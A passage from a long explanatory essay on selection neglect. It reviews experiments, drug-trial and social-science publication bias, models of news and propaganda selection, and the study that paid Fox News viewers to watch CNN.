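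So a vague warning that the evidence was incomplete made almost no difference to students when they didn't know what was missing. Enke's hint did help, but his participants already knew that the missing numbers were on the other side of 100 and only needed to remember them.

Students who didn't know the rule were about as confident as those who did, and all three groups grew more confident as the rounds went on. They had good reason to become suspicious. They knew that no urn had more than 60 red balls, yet a student whose urn had 40 would typically have seen 20 red balls and only three blue by the end. Even with 60 red balls in the urn, a fair sample would be that lopsided only about once in 200 tries. Courses in statistics didn't help, and students who did better on a test of reflective thinking tended to take the balls they were shown at face value more consistently.

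López-Pérez and colleagues don't think this is necessarily irrational. Someone who doesn't know the selection rule has to assume something, and assuming there isn't one makes the problem manageable. That is a fair defence of the early guesses, but it is harder to defend the growing confidence of students whose evidence had become almost impossible to reconcile with their assumption.

### Learning from other people's choices

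Evidence is often selected without anyone meaning to hide anything. Someone thinking of opening a restaurant can ask restaurant owners how it went, but people who decided against it can't say how their restaurants would have done.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, studied this problem with an investment game. Each project consists of three ten-sided dice and succeeds if they add up to at least 22. The investor sees one die and decides whether to pay €1 to get €3.40 back if the project succeeds. Investing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 29%, which requires a 9 or a 10, since an 8 gives a 28% chance.

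Participants played in groups of three, and each member saw a different die. They could also see a growing record of how the other two members' projects had turned out, sorted by the value of the die they themselves could see. But the record included only projects the others had chosen to invest in. The others invested when their own die was high, so the record made every value look better than it was. For example, a project with a 6 on one die succeeds 15% of the time, but if the other two players invest whenever their own die shows 6 or more, 30% of the recorded projects with a 6 on that die will have succeeded. A player who trusts the record will invest on a 6 and lose 49 cents on average.

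By the last five rounds, players who saw this record were willing to invest on 36% of the possible die values. A control group who saw the outcomes of all projects, including those nobody invested in, were willing to invest on 28%. Someone who reasoned perfectly would have invested on 20%, and someone who trusted the record completely would have invested on 50%. Players therefore invested too readily even without selected evidence, and selection added 8 percentage points, about a quarter of the 30 that trusting the record completely would have added. All of them had a full description of how the dice determined success, so they could have ignored the record.

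Barron and colleagues also replaced one member of each group with a computer that could see all three dice and invested only in projects that would succeed. Players knew this, but the share of values on which they were willing to invest still rose to about 42%. The computer's perfect choices made the record look better, and so made it a worse guide for players who couldn't see all three dice.

The effect disappeared when all three players saw the same die. The others still invested selectively, but they based their choices on a number the player could also see. Among projects with a 9, nothing else affected which ones were recorded, so the record showed the true success rate for a 9. Selection doesn't mislead people when it depends only on something they have already taken into account. Advice from people who judged a decision the same way as the listener may therefore be less misleading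 than advice from people who noticed things the listener can't.

In a second experiment, conducted online, Barron and colleagues compared people's investments with the same people's choices between lotteries with stated odds. This separated their beliefs about the projects from their taste for risk. The great majority were at least partly misled by the record, though fewer were misled when the process behind the projects was simpler.

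### Silence from someone with a motive

Nobody in the investment game gains by hiding failures, but a seller with a poor product does. According to the unravelling argument, hiding shouldn't work, because buyers will assume the worst about anything a seller doesn't disclose. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests this with a game in which one player has private information and chooses whether to disclose it to another.

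Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to their predictions. So unravelling fails here because receivers judge silence too generously and senders expect them to, unlike in the models where it fails because buyers are unsure whether the seller has any information.

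Enke found that feedback had no effect. His participants had only six practice tasks in which to learn how to estimate missing numbers. A receiver in a disclosure game needs to learn something simpler, that silence usually means bad news, and repetition may be enough to teach it.

### Fair statisticians with unfair samples

The psychologists Klaus Fiedler and Peter Juslin proposed an account in 2006 that fits many of these results. As Enke summarises it, people are reasonably skilled statisticians who make one naive assumption, that their samples are unbiased. They apply the average or proportion in their sample directly to the population. On this view, many errors of judgement come from people's samples rather than from faulty processing. A hospital doctor might overestimate how dangerous a disease is because the mild cases stay at home, even though the doctor has remembered and counted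 every patient correctly.

This explains why Enke's control group, which saw all of the information on the screen, combined it almost perfectly. It also explains why the habit persists, since using the average of a sample is the right thing to do when the sample is fair and people have no other information.

The account fits less well when people have other information they should use. In Enke's version with random draws, the sample was fair, but people ignored what they knew about the missing numbers. People also seem worse at judging how much to trust a sample than at working out its average. In the urn experiment, seeing more balls didn't make students more confident, though a larger sample is more reliable.

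### Counting the same report twice

Taking evidence at face value also causes errors when people receive the same item more than once. Newspapers that look independent may all rely on one press agency, and several friends may have heard a story from the same person. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people allow for this.

Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. In one task, the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these four numbers, and their best answer was the average, 7.75. A second group saw A's estimate of 12 and three other numbers, 10.5, 11 and 6, which were the averages of A's estimate with those of B, C and D.

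The second group had the same information as the first. They could recover B's estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, which gives 9, and could do the same for C and D. But many people simply averaged the four messages, which gives 9.875. This method gives computer A a weight of 62.5%, instead of the 25% that it deserves, because A's estimate contributes to every message. (The container actually held 10 items, so the wrong method did better in this task, but people who saw overlapping messages earned less overall.)

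As in Enke's selection experiment, most people corrected either fully or hardly at all. Neglect almost disappeared when there were only two messages to combine. It also shrank when participants worked on both the independent and the overlapping versions, which drew their attention to the difference. The vast majority then answered correctly, so most people could do the arithmetic once they noticed that a correction was needed.

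Repetition makes people overreact to a shared source. On average this doesn't push them in any particular direction, because the source's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but it can magnify the effect of selected evidence. Suppose a report is twice as probable if a claim is true as if it is false. It should move someone from even odds to 2 to 1, a credence of 0.67. If they read it in five newspapers and count each version as separate evidence, they will reach 32 to 1, a credence of 0.97. If an editor also chose the report because it supported the claim, even 0.67 may be too high.

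### From the screen to the world

In these experiments, people corrected well when they knew the rule, had only a few items to consider, and could easily work out what was missing. All three conditions rarely hold in daily life, so laboratory experiments may underestimate the problem. When Barron and colleagues left out the description of how the dice determined success, players invested even more than players who were given it.

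But the laboratory could also exaggerate neglect. Participants may rely on whatever the screen shows because they assume the experimenter put it there for them to use. Barron and colleagues replied to this objection that confused or wary players would have invested cautiously, whereas theirs invested too much. That answers the objection for the investment game, but perhaps not for every task. Outside the laboratory, people know that salesmen and lawyers have something to gain, and they can look for another source.

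In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave some participants the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute and others the arguments for both. Everyone then predicted how many of those who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff. People who had read one side predicted too much support for it, although they knew they hadn't read the other. They were also more confident than the people who had read both sides, but generally less accurate. A one-sided case may feel more certain because its arguments don't contradict each other.

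Two older studies, both described by López-Pérez and colleagues, had similar results. In a 1980 experiment by Hamill and others, people learned about a single welfare recipient. The case influenced their attitudes to welfare recipients in general by the same amount whether they had been told it was highly typical or highly atypical. A 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer looked at companies that advertise only their best-performing investment funds. Both novices and professional investors responded to the adverts as though the funds were an ordinary selection of the company's funds.

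Experience with a particular kind of selected evidence might help people allow for the selection more than general expertise does. González, De Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, a preliminary draft, tested this with 182 captains in Colombia's national police, who had served an average of 14 years. Each captain saw the number of crimes reported in two invented neighbourhoods and the probability that a crime in each would be reported, and had to say which had more crime. For example, 60 reports from a neighbourhood where 40% of crimes are reported imply 150 crimes, while 30 reports from one where 19% are reported imply about 158. The captains had an on-screen calculator and a minute for each decision.

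When the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, the captains chose correctly 77% of the time. When it had less crime, they chose correctly only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. In one round they could choose one piece of information besides the number of reports, and 36% chose something other than the reporting rates, such as residents' average age. Captains whose last job involved using crime reports to assign patrols were more likely to ask for the reporting rates, so relevant experience seems to help somewhat.

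Making the reporting rates more prominent didn't reduce neglect. Some captains received recommendations from a program that they knew had adjusted for these rates. Those who tended to ignore the rates often overruled the program when it disagreed with the raw numbers, but were more willing to follow a different program that didn't adjust for the rates. González and colleagues conclude that these captains misunderstood the problem, and that information or good advice alone may not correct the misunderstanding.

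The captains were shown the rates, but in their real work they have to rely on surveys of victims, which suggest that 43% of crimes are reported in Bogotá and only 22% in rural areas. Two places with the same amount of crime could therefore differ almost twofold in reported crime. Most people who follow the news have no similar estimate of the share of uneventful days, failed predictions or contented customers that goes unreported. They have to guess the selection rule, and a wrong guess can be as misleading as ignoring selection.

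## Why does the published and discussed evidence differ from all the evidence?

To allow for missing evidence, a reader needs some idea of how much is missing. Usually nobody knows, but a few organisations keep complete lists of the studies on particular questions, and researchers have compared these lists with what journals published.

### Counting the missing drug trials

The best-known list of trials, published or not, belongs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale in the United States. A company seeking approval must report all its trials of whether the drug works, including the failures. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on twelve antidepressants with the medical journals. Ioannidis (2008) recounts in *Effectiveness of antidepressants* that the files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38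 trials to be positive, meaning that the drug had clearly beaten a placebo, and journals published 37 of them. About a third of the 74 trials never appeared in a journal.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) re-examined these trials and added 30 more, on four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. For the older drugs, journal articles matched the FDA's judgment on only 11% of the trials that the agency had not judged positive. Companies had left the rest unpublished or presented them as successes. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that the older drugs beat placebo by 0.41 standard deviations (a measure of how widely patients' scores vary), but the advantage was 0.31 in the FDA's data.

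Of the 30 newer trials, 15 were positive, and journals reported all of them. Of the other 15, journals reported seven accurately, never published six, and published two only in a joint analysis. Those two both tested the drug desvenlafaxine, and neither had shown a clear benefit on the analysis planned in advance. The article combined them, used a different method for patients who had dropped out, and opened by reporting a significant benefit. It did not mention the separate failures until the fifth page of the results.

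The published record of another drug, vilazodone, was more one-sided. Five of its seven trials failed, and none of those five appeared in a journal. Someone searching the literature would have found only two trials, both successful. The drug's advantage over placebo was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files.

Across the four newer drugs, journals overstated the benefit by 0.05, half as much as before. The gap disappears if Turner and colleagues count only the doses that the FDA clearly approved. But the FDA tends to approve the doses that did well, so this narrower comparison leaves out many of the failures.

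### Results that nobody wrote up

Academics have less money at stake than drug companies, but they hold back results too. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced 221 experiments that an American programme, Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, ran between 2002 and 2012. Researchers propose survey experiments, reviewers choose the best, and the programme runs them on representative samples of American adults. Every experiment had therefore passed a quality check before anyone knew its result.

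By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A null result does not meet that standard. About 41% of the experiments strongly supported the researchers' hypotheses, 22% gave null results, and the rest were mixed. About 60% of the strong results were published, compared with 20% of the null ones. So strong results outnumbered null results by about two to one among all the experiments, but by between five and six to one among the published ones.

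Most of the loss happened before any editor was involved, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the experiments that they did write up, those with stronger results were not significantly more likely to be published. Journals may still be partly responsible, since researchers may have written up only the null results that they thought an editor would like.

Franco and colleagues also asked researchers why they had not written up their null results. Of the 26 who gave detailed answers, fifteen had assumed that nobody would publish a null result, though some of them found their results interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two left their null results unpublished and later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using weaker evidence from smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit.

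*The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) followed up later projects from the same programme. Researchers were still less likely to write up insignificant results, but the tendency was much weaker than in the previous decade.

### How much the filter distorts

Most fields have no archive of this kind, so researchers estimate the missing results from the ones they can see. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used a language model to classify about 100,000 political science articles published since 2010, after checking that it classified articles better than trained graduate students. Of the nearly 40,000 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract, 18% reported at least one null result, and fewer than 2% reported only null results. According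 to the consensus paper *Ending publication bias* (2025), null findings are just as rare in articles on animal models of stroke.

The expected share of null results depends on statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. Briggs and colleagues take an earlier estimate of 25% for political science and assume, generously, that three-quarters of the hypotheses researchers test are true. True hypotheses produce significant results in 0.75 × 0.25 = 19% of all tests, and false ones add another 1% by chance, so about 80% of tests should come out null. A study that runs five independent tests has a one-in-three chance of finding nothing significant. For this to be consistent with the abstracts, a study that finds nothing must have only about a 4% chance of being published with a null result in its abstract. Under a range of assumptions, significant results are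 between ten and a hundred times as likely as null ones to enter the published record.

That is far more than the threefold gap among the survey experiments. Part of the difference comes from what each team measured. The survey experiments had large samples and took effort to win, so researchers had more reason than usual to publish whatever they found. An abstract can also omit a null result that the article reports, which does less harm than leaving the whole study unpublished. Briggs and colleagues can't distinguish these omissions from studies that researchers abandoned, or from those in which they tried several analyses until one was significant.

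Even if every published study is sound, publishing only significant results exaggerates effects. When a study has 25% power, its estimate must be about one and a half times the true effect to be significant, and significant estimates average twice the true effect. Averaging a hundred of them gives a very precise answer that is twice as large as it should be, and adding more studies selected the same way won't correct it.

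Bartoš and colleagues estimated the size of this exaggeration from more than 68,000 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies (*Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine*, 2024). Correcting for selection reduced the median effect from 0.24 to 0.13 standard deviations in medicine, from 0.37 to 0.26 in psychology, and from 0.20 to 0.07 in economics. These corrections rely on a statistical model of how selection works, so they are less reliable than a comparison with the FDA's files.

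### What registration has changed

In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered beforehand. Registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005. A 2007 American law required companies to register most trials and post the basic results. Journals accurately reported 11% of the trials of older antidepressants that weren't positive, compared with 47% for newer antidepressants. For the two newest drugs, they reported every trial accurately.

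Turner and colleagues think that the new rules played a major part, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have brought much of the improvement without them. Their newer group contains only four drugs. Enforcement has also been weak. By their account, the American authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected, and many journals that claimed to require registration still published trials registered late or not at all.

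Registration makes a study's existence public, but authors and editors can still decide what to do with the study after seeing the result. In political science, 6% of preregistered articles reported only null results in their abstracts, compared with 2% of all articles. At least one null result appeared in the abstracts of 39% of preregistered articles, compared with 18% of all articles. Preregistration became much more common over the period, but the share of all articles with only null results stayed at about 1.7%. One reason is that even in 2023, only about 7% of articles outside the top three journals were preregistered. Briggs and colleagues warn that researchers who choose to preregister may already have been more willing to report null results.

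Registered reports go further by having the journal review the question and method, and commit to publishing, before the researchers collect any data, so the result can't affect the decision. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary articles reported significant results but only 44% of registered reports did. Researchers may take riskier ideas to registered reports, which would explain some of the gap, but a rate of 96% would be hard to reach without selection, however good psychologists were at choosing hypotheses. More than 300 journals had adopted the format by late 2021, though few major medical journals had.

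### Why news is full of exceptions

A bridge collapse happens at a particular time and place, so a reporter can photograph and describe it, while the thousands of bridges that stayed up that day provide no event to report. News outlets also depend on attention, and readers prefer what is new, surprising or extreme. Edwin Slosson, the first editor of the American agency Science Service, observed that the public notices exceptions to the rule more than the rule itself, and that science news usually came in short paragraphs about the fastest, hottest or smallest thing in the world. Editors today can see exactly which headlines attract readers, which makes it easier to publish similar ones.

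News seldom has an equivalent of the FDA's files, so researchers often study its effects with models. In *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (2023), Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall represent each event by a number, such as the severity of a hurricane season, where zero is what the public regards as normal. The true values follow a bell curve. Readers learn about events only from reports, and they estimate the average and the spread as though the reports were unselected. When journalists report every event, readers form accurate beliefs.

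Suppose hurricanes have become worse, so that the average season is now one standard deviation above what people think of as normal. If journalists report only striking seasons, those more than one standard deviation from normal in either direction, they leave out nearly half of all seasons. Readers conclude that the average is 1.66 standard deviations above normal.

Suppose instead that journalists try to be fair by reporting one season below normal for every season above it. Only 16% of seasons are below normal, but they make up half of the reports, and readers put the average at 0.38. If journalists follow both practices, seasons at least 1 milder than normal are 2% of all seasons but 50% of those readers hear about.

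Every report in these examples is true. How much harm the coverage does depends on how far the public's idea of normal is from the real average. If the two matched, equal space would do no harm, and the preference for striking events would only make readers think that seasons vary more than they do. Mohseni and colleagues point out that a mistaken idea of what is normal can make the coverage more misleading, and that the coverage can then sustain the mistake.

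They also model journalists who exaggerate the numbers. If journalists double every figure, readers put the average hurricane season at 2. Equal space then lowers their estimate to 0.76, which is closer to the truth. This is why equal space tended to reduce readers' errors across all the simulations, though it never did so on its own.

That benefit disappears when readers tend to ignore reports far from what they already believe. Selecting striking events and giving opposing sides equal space both leave few moderate reports, so readers who start on different sides drift towards different extremes. Two readers with the same starting belief can also end up far apart if the first few reports they see happen to differ. Exaggeration doesn't split readers this way because it leaves plenty of moderate reports, so selecting among true reports can divide the public more than inflating reports does.

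The readers in this model are more gullible than most real ones. They never notice that the reports look nothing like a bell curve. They are also given only a number, whereas a newspaper article may explain how unusual an event is. Mohseni and colleagues recommend that journalists always provide that context, and note that some outlets no longer run stories about single scientific studies.

### Misleading people with other people's studies

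Companies can also select evidence deliberately. In December 1953, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met to plan a response to research linking smoking to cancer. They set up a research committee, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised the studies favourable to smoking and questioned the others. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented this campaign. It is hard to tell from the history alone how much difference it made, because smoking was popular and the companies also gave money to politicians.

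*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a model to isolate the effect of sharing only convenient studies. For example, an old treatment might work half the time and a new one 55% of the time. Scientists know that the new treatment is either slightly better or slightly worse, but not which. In each round, those who favour it test it on, say, ten patients and share the results with their colleagues. Policymakers start out doubtful, run no tests, and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and shows all the policymakers each trial in which the new treatment worked less than half the time.

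The propagandist has plenty of misleading trials to share, because 26% of ten-patient trials will make the better treatment look worse by chance. If twenty scientists each run one trial, about five will be misleading. A policymaker's odds that the new treatment is better rise by a factor of 1.22 with each success and fall by the same factor with each failure. An average trial has one more success than failure, but an average misleading trial has three more failures than successes. The propagandist's five trials therefore outweigh the reports of about fifteen scientists, and a policymaker must hear directly from sixteen of the twenty to keep the same odds. If they hear from only five, their odds will fall to about a ninth of what they were in a single round.

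In many of the simulations, the scientists agreed on the better treatment while the policymakers became almost certain that the worse one was better, even though nobody had faked a result or done bad research.

Larger studies are much less likely to be misleading. With a hundred patients in each trial, 13% of trials are misleading, compared with fewer than 0.1% when each has a thousand. Adding scientists can make things worse if they also run small studies and the policymaker still hears from only five scientists, because the propagandist then has more misleading trials to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues would therefore prefer that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine their small studies before publishing.

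A company can also pay for its own trials and publish the ones it likes. In the model, the company does best by making them as small as possible. With a thousand patients, one large trial would almost certainly show that the new treatment is better. A thousand trials of one patient each would produce about 450 failures, and a company that published only those would make it look as though the treatment never worked. But sharing what other people have already found is often cheaper and safer. The tobacco industry also supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, because his work gave the industry another cause to point to.

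When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly. The balanced journalist never did better than one who picked results at random. With ten-patient trials, two randomly chosen results would typically multiply a policymaker's odds by about 1.5, while a balanced pair would multiply them by about 1.1.

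The policymakers in the model take every result at face value, and they count a trial twice if they hear about it from both the scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern was the same. They didn't model policymakers who become suspicious of a source that reports only bad news about one treatment. A sceptical buyer like Milgrom's would discount such a source heavily, so the model best describes people who neglect selection. The experiments on missing numbers and missing balls suggest that many people do, but the model can't show how many people in government did in the 1950s.

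### Facts that belong to a side

In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis considers people who don't want to mislead anyone but can't safely say everything they know. If a single speaker is biased, listeners can compare that speaker's reports with everyone else's. This doesn't work if all the speakers in a community are under the same pressure.

Davis imagines a society with two factions, the Blues and the Greens. A third of all facts sound as though they support the Blues, a third sound as though they support the Greens, and a third are grey and help neither. In a Green city, people can always report green and grey facts safely. But anyone who reports more than one blue fact for every three green ones comes under suspicion of secretly being a Blue, and the further they go beyond that limit, the more they suffer, through online attacks, lost friends or missed promotions. The same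 thing happens in Blue cities with the colours swapped. (Davis says that social pressure in left-leaning American circles prompted the essay, but that the argument applies to either side.)

An honest resident who reports what they see will mention facts of all three colours equally often. Their Green neighbours will see this as Blue propaganda and punish them the same way whether they are partisan or just tactless. Most people who want to be honest will therefore say only true things but leave out enough blue facts to avoid punishment. Newcomers who believe the community's claim to speak the truth will be misled, and puzzled by the reaction when they report all three colours equally.

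To estimate the harm, Davis supposes that a decision depends on nine facts, three of each colour, and that its quality depends on how evenly public discussion covers them. He measures evenness with entropy, which reaches its maximum of 3.17 when every fact gets equal attention. If Green partisans suppress all the blue facts, entropy falls to 2.58. If cautious residents stay within the limit, each can mention only one blue fact, but they don't all choose the same one. All nine facts then come up, though the blue ones come up a third as often as the others, and entropy is 3.03. The partisans' discussion is therefore as broad as an even discussion of six facts, and the cautious residents' discussion is as broad as an even discussion of about eight.

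Davis made up the equal thirds, the three-to-one limit, the nine equally important facts and the measure of quality, and warns readers not to assume that they match the real world. Davis chose the last two to keep the arithmetic easy. The comforting score of 3.03 also depends on people choosing different blue facts. If everyone chose the least offensive one, the other two would never come up, and the score would be 2.81.

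Entropy also doesn't measure which side the missing facts support. Suppose that each green fact doubles the odds that a Green policy is right and each blue fact halves them. The nine facts together leave the odds even. Someone who hears three green facts and one blue fact from a cautious friend will reach odds of 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. They could correct this by talking to enough people to hear all three blue facts, as long as they counted each fact once. If they gave more weight to the facts they heard more often, they would still think that the evidence favoured the Greens.

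### Does it help to admit the selection?

Davis sums up his advice to declare omissions in the slogan "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind".

How well this works depends on what the speaker admits. Suppose the cautious friend says, "I'll tell you every green and grey fact, but only one blue fact for every three green ones." A listener who hears seven facts and knows there are nine can work out that the two missing ones are blue, and their odds return to even. If they don't know the total, they learn only that there is at least one blue fact and may be more.

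Laboratory evidence also suggests that specific admissions help more than vague ones. In the urn experiment by López-Pérez and colleagues, knowing the exact selection rule protected students, but a warning that some balls were missing hardly helped. A newspaper that admits to a political leaning, or a journal that admits to favouring significant results, gives readers only a vague warning. Even knowing the exact rule isn't always enough, since many of Enke's participants knew how the numbers were selected and still neglected the missing ones.

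Admitting selection can also be risky. In a Green city, "I'm leaving out some blue facts" may sound like something a Blue would say, and Davis recommends the admission only where people can make it without being punished. On the whole, though, selecting evidence openly seems likely to do less harm than selecting it secretly, provided that the speaker states the rule and the listener can find out how many items there were. Trial registers help people find that number. A doctor who learns that vilazodone had seven trials, and can find only two, has good reason to suspect that the other five went badly, but still needs the FDA's files to find out that the drug's advantage over placebo was 0.16.

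## How can someone be confident of one view and then of its opposite?

A doctor who relied on vilazodone's two published trials would probably have kept overrating the drug. People who continue reading may instead become sure of a claim, then sure that it is false, then fairly sure of it again, even if every statement they read is true.

Suppose a town is arguing about whether its new tram line has helped local shops. Twenty facts bear on the question, ten on each side, and each one doubles the odds in favour of its side. A resident who starts at even odds reads a pamphlet containing five of the facts in the tram's favour. The resident takes the pamphlet at face value and doubles the odds five times, to 32 to 1, or 97% confidence that the tram has helped. A newspaper column then gives eight facts against, which divide the odds by 256, to 1 to 8, or 11%. A campaigner replies with the other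 five facts in favour, and the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. Finally, a shopkeeper mentions the last two facts against, and the resident is back at 50%.

By then the resident has heard all the evidence, and 50% is the right answer. But nobody tells readers when a list is complete, and most people stop long before the end. Someone who read only the pamphlet would still be 97% sure that the tram had helped.

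### Why the resident's credence swings

The facts arrived in one-sided batches. If facts for and against had alternated, the resident's credence would have stayed between 50% and 67%. Random selection would have kept it moderate nearly as well. Five facts drawn at random from the twenty would split three to two about 70% of the time, leaving the resident at 67% or 33%, and would all favor the same side only about 3% of the time.

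How far a belief can swing also depends on how many facts there are on each side. With three on each side, no order of reading could have taken the resident above 89% or below 11%. With ten, the upper limit is 99.9%, and a later author has room to outweigh an earlier one. The newspaper column needed five facts to cancel the pamphlet and three more to bring the odds to 1 to 8. With only five, it would have returned the resident to 50%. A rebuttal can reverse a belief with fewer new facts, because it also removes old ones. A columnist who showed that the pamphlet's five facts had innocent explanations would have needed only three new ones to bring the resident down to 11%.

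The resident also did not allow for how the authors chose their facts, which is selection neglect. A neighbour might read the same four accounts but assume that each author is an advocate who looked for facts on one side and used as many as there was room for. The neighbour thinks that a question like this offers about sixty facts, each with a two-thirds chance of pointing towards the truth, which is why each one doubles the odds. An advocate for the wrong side would then have around twenty facts to choose from, and would fail to find the ten needed to fill an account only about once in a thousand times. Like the list of thirty scandals, the four accounts therefore give the neighbour almost no evidence about which side is right.

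The column is evidence for a neighbour who expects advocacy but knows that there are only twenty facts, because if the tram had helped, an opponent could find eight facts against it only 34% of the time.

| After reading | Takes each account at face value | Expects advocates and about sixty facts | Expects advocates and exactly twenty facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five facts for | 97% | 50% | 54% |
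| Eight facts against | 11% | 50% | 29% |
| The other five for | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| The last two against | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The neighbour who knows the total goes from 29% to 77% confidence without making a mistake, so a swing in belief doesn't prove bad reasoning. Anyone who uses changes in belief to detect errors has to allow for the changes that good evidence justifies.

### One reader and several ancient histories

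In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander, who also wrote the essay about cardiologists, describes swings like the resident's. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a rewriting of ancient history that professional historians reject. It seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he couldn't believe he had been so foolish. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He kept changing his mind through several more rounds of replies.

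Alexander escaped by reading other unorthodox authors, some of them almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and not because the mainstream case finally won him over. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories couldn't all be true. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, and others to a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe.

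This is one man's recollection, but the conditions match those in the tram example. The authors wrote one-sided books and had an enormous supply of ancient texts and ruins to choose from, and Alexander knew too little to notice what they had left out. Starting out doubtful does little to protect a beginner. If someone gives a theory like Velikovsky's a 1% chance before opening the book, eight facts that each double the odds, taken at face value, raise that to 72%.

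Alexander's title borrows the psychological term "learned helplessness", which describes animals that stop trying to escape shocks after learning that nothing they do makes a difference. He applies the idea to arguments. If false arguments in some field convince him as often as true ones do, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his previous opinion. He will agree that the argument makes sense and refuse to change his mind.

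Alexander limits this rule to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning. But he thinks most people should apply it much more widely, because politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking partners could otherwise argue them into anything. Doctors already do something similar when they ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them. He also speculates, without testing the idea, that engineers are overrepresented among terrorists partly because clever people have seldom been fooled by an argument, and so never learned to distrust a convincing one.

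### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran an experiment that changed what other people watched, whereas Alexander had changed his own reading. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they explain that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, an American network that favours Republicans, and very little of its rivals CNN and MSNBC. They wrote to these households, surveyed those who replied, and asked who would watch a different channel for money.

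That left 763 people. Their average age was 54, according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, and 92% of them called themselves Republicans. They watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. Broockman and Kalla randomly chose 304 of them and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings from 31 August to 25 September 2020, two months before a presidential election. Viewers earned the money only if they could answer questions about the programmes, and they got an average of 12.4 out of 15 right. They watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). The other participants received no offer and answered the same surveys.

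The two networks selected very different facts that month. CNN devoted 21,244 words to President Trump's failures to protect people from COVID-19, and Fox devoted 2,086. On the severity of the disease, CNN had 10,251 words and Fox had 709. Fox said more about the harm done by racial protests and what the networks called extreme racial ideologies. *Over 700 Fox News viewers were paid to watch CNN* (Taylor, 2022) reports 15,003 words on Fox and 1,712 on CNN. Fox also covered the agreements between Israel and several Arab states about fifteen times as much as CNN did, as Kalla pointed out in a television interview described in CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Broockman and Kalla call this practice "partisan coverage filtering". They didn't assume that CNN was the more objective network, and would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if a Democrat had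 been president.

Three days after the payments ended, the viewers who had switched were 5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that people suffer from long COVID. They were 11 points less likely to think that the president should focus on violent protesters rather than the virus, and 13 points less likely to expect more shootings of police by Black Lives Matter activists if Joe Biden won. Their rating of Trump fell by about 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale for how warmly people feel towards someone.

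Press accounts repeated these striking results, but the changes were smaller when averaged over many questions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports average changes of between 0.05 and 0.07 standard deviations in attitudes to the issues in the news and in ratings of the candidates, and some of those averages were not statistically significant.

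The viewers learned more about the subjects that CNN covered, but the switch had no visible effect on how they voted, which party they identified with, or their general attitudes to race, policing and climate change. Their trust in Trump fell, but their trust in Biden didn't rise.

Those who switched also disagreed more strongly, by 0.20 standard deviations, with the statement that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. Viewers can't see what a channel leaves out by watching only that channel, but watching a rival that selects stories differently reveals some of the gaps. Their opinions of CNN didn't change, although CNN was leaving things out too.

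Two months later, most viewers had gone back to Fox and the changes in their opinions had faded. Kalla said that viewers preferred to "just watch the side that makes them feel good". The television data showed no statistically significant rise in CNN viewing after the payments stopped, though there was some evidence that a few people kept watching.

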